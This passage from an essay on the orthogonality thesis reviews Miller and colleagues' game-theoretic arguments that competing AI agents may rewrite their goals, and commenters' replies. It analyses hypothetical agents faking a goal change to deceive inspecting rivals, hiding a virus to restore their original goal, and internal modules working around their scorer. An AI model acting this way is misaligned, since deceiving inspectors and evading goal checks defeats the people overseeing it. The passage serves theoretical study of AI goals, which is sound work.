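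Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us for the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Others argued that intelligence gains more energy than it uses, since the species that thinks most controls most of the energy on Earth, and that a fleet of simple probes would lose to one with a better military strategy. These replies are convincing while there are still useful things to discover, but less so once every competitor knows all the useful science. Selection might then favour a locust's goal over both paperclips and intelligence.

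### Changing a goal to reassure others

In the examples so far, rivals respond to what an agent does. Miller and colleagues, who define their strong thesis by reference to the agent's environment, consider what happens when rivals also respond to what it *wants*. They describe three kinds of environment:

1. The agent is by far the most powerful one around. It needn't worry about how others treat it, and keeps its goal.
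2. A few other agents are strong enough to matter. The agent will probably make some changes to its utility function, and which changes it makes will probably depend on its intelligence.
3. Many similar agents compete to survive, and any that falls slightly behind will die. Under certain plausible conditions, the agent gives up almost its entire original goal.

An agent will change its utility function if it expects the change to score well by its current one. According to Miller and colleagues, this will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and those others can see at least part of its utility function.

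Suppose a paperclip maximiser has powerful neighbours who can inspect its utility function and don't like what they find. If it keeps its goal, it has a 10% chance of surviving, in which case it will make 1,000 paperclips. If it visibly gives half the weight in its utility function to the neighbours' interests, it has a 90% chance of surviving, but will make only 500. The expected numbers of paperclips are:

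Keep the goal: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

Change the goal: 0.9 × 500 = 450

An agent that cares only about paperclips should therefore start caring about other things too. If its paperclip output is proportional to the weight it gives paperclips, it could shift almost 89% of that weight to other goals and still make more paperclips than it would have otherwise.

It can seem impossible for an agent that values paperclips to get more of them by changing its utility function from U to U′. Let π be the best policy according to U, and π′ the best policy according to U′. If π′ leads to more paperclips than π, then π was not the best policy according to U, and the agent could apparently just follow π′ and keep U.

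Miller and colleagues answer that π′ can include the act of changing U. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions, who will shoot you and then destroy everything you value unless you change your utility function. Acting differently without changing it won't help. Similarly, if the paperclip maximiser gave half its output to its neighbours but kept U, they would see U and it would still have only a 10% chance. The best policy according to U is therefore to replace U. This exception to the argument from Gandhi's pill follows from the same reasoning.

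### Promises, threats and fakes

An agent can gain from a new goal in other ways. Suppose it promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has, it has no reason to reward her. She can foresee this, so she won't cooperate. If it visibly changes itself so that it would hate to break its word, she can trust it. Or suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would find anything less than $80 unbearable will probably get $80, though two such agents would both get nothing.

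Complete honesty isn't always best. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if it isn't sure which it faces. Suppose the agent loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows that the agent can't lie, it will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the agent loses 50 on average. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker won't believe what it says and will only raid the fields, so the agent loses 10.

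The paperclip maximiser would do best by fooling its neighbours with a fake change of goal. If the fake succeeded, it would have a 90% chance of making all 1,000 paperclips, or 900 on average. If being caught returned its average to 100, faking would beat a real change unless the chance of being caught was above 56%. The neighbours know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. The agent could show them its code, or let a program trusted by all inspect the code and report only the utility function. But the agent might also hide a virus that later restores the old goal. Miller and colleagues expect agents with new goals to spend resources searching themselves for such viruses, and this expense makes changing goals less attractive.

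A series of goal changes can go badly wrong even if each one looks sensible. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each gives half its weight to the other's goal. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 200 of each object, while surrender would produce 1,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' shared goal, war scores 200 and surrender 500, so they surrender, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up wanting to get rid of paperclips.

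At the time of the first change, it could have prevented this by adding a rule against any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But the rule would make it a less reliable ally, since part of it would still serve the original goal.

### When everyone is on the edge of survival

Competition between many equals produces the most extreme result. Miller and colleagues assume that the agents need the same scarce resources, have the same technology, die if they fall slightly behind, and don't coordinate to limit the competition. Each day, the agents pair up at random, and two agents can cooperate reliably only if they show each other that they have goals that favour cooperation. If one agent gives these goals 51% of its weight and a competitor gives them 50%, others will prefer the first as a partner. The competitor then has to go to 52%, and so on, until the agents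 give little weight to anything else.

Agents could escape this competitive pressure by agreeing on a limit, though each would be tempted to break the agreement when only one neighbour could see it do so. They also might not all end up with the same goal. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but ruin each other, a mixture of the two can be stable. A former paperclip maximiser would probably still give paperclips a little weight, because it would have agreed to change its goal only if the change increased the expected number of paperclips.

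This is a good argument against the thesis that Miller and colleagues call strong, provided agents can read one another's goals. Like Sicart's games, it is less damaging to Yudkowsky's thesis, because the handicap comes from how others react to what is inside the agent. It isn't clear that greater intelligence pushes goals in one direction. Miller and colleagues argue that smarter agents will understand game theory better and so change their goals, but a smarter agent may also be better at faking a change, or strong enough not to need one. Which goals do well also depends on who is watching, so the maximiser could have kept its goal among neighbours who loved paperclips.

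### Designed minds and minds that win contests

The main objection in the comments on lumpenspace's essay applies to both arguments. One commenter said that the weak and strong theses both concern the difficulties of building a mind from scratch, given a deep understanding of intelligence, rather than those of growing a mind or finding one through a competition between programs. The commenter considered it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others. They took the thesis to be only that, in a universe with no competing agents, someone who understood intelligence could build a mind to pursue any goal without too much extra difficulty.

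Lumpenspace answered that the dispute was about the strong thesis, that intelligence and goals are orthogonal. Another participant gave the better answer that people use the thesis to support conclusions that don't follow from it. When someone suggests that an advanced AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal, others reply "but orthogonality thesis", as though the possibility of a paperclip maximiser showed that one was likely. In a small poll quoted in the thread, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and final goals have no relationship, or an extremely weak one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar complaint, and adds that the confusion exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

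The objection is right about Yudkowsky's thesis, which concerns possible designs, but the answer is right that forecasts about real AI systems need more than a claim about what is possible, because companies train these systems and then use them to compete. A third commenter suggested keeping the name "empirical orthogonality" for the claim lumpenspace disputes, and complained that the essay introduces this name but uses "strong orthogonality" in its title.

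### An agent with no rivals

If one agent defeated or outgrew all the others, neither argument would have much force, because nobody would be left to outgrow it or demand that it change its goal. In their preprint *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) wrote that the "full" thesis applies to such an agent. In the published version, they wrote that the weak thesis does. This is more careful, because their weak thesis needs only one suitable environment for each pairing of intelligence and goal. They add that an agent that dominates the solar system might still expect to meet equals elsewhere, and so might treat life on Earth well as a signal to them.

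Lumpenspace calls this case the crux, since a narrow goal might have to win only once, but doubts that the winner could relax much. The agent would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict, and intelligence helps with all of these. Rome and the British Empire each dominated a smaller world, and neither escaped selection. The British Empire was very inventive, then stagnated and broke up, and its parts went on competing.

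A paperclip maximiser could do all this work to make paperclips, though. Empires are a doubtful comparison because they consisted of millions of people who had their own aims and left the work to others when they died, whereas a program can copy itself and check the copies. One commenter added that the largest organisations on Earth have controlled a growing share of its resources over time, so a stable ruler may exist before anyone settles other stars.

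The comparison works better if the agent is made of competing parts. A commenter sympathetic to Land imagined a mind in which one module scores possible futures by a simple rule and never gets smarter, while the modules around it keep improving. Those other modules might develop drives of their own and learn to work around the scorer, much as people use contraception despite the drives evolution gave them. This is close to Christiano's worry about processes that spread inside an agent, and it doesn't require an outside rival.

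A commenter on a draft of lumpenspace's essay thought the whole dispute depends on whether a lone agent could keep its goal forever, and expected the answer to vary with the goal. In the commenter's view, an engineer with enough time and money could build such an agent if the goal were simple enough to state in a strict programming language and burn into a chip. Richer goals, such as making things that satisfy some ideal of beauty, might contain contradictions that nobody notices until the agent is pursuing them.
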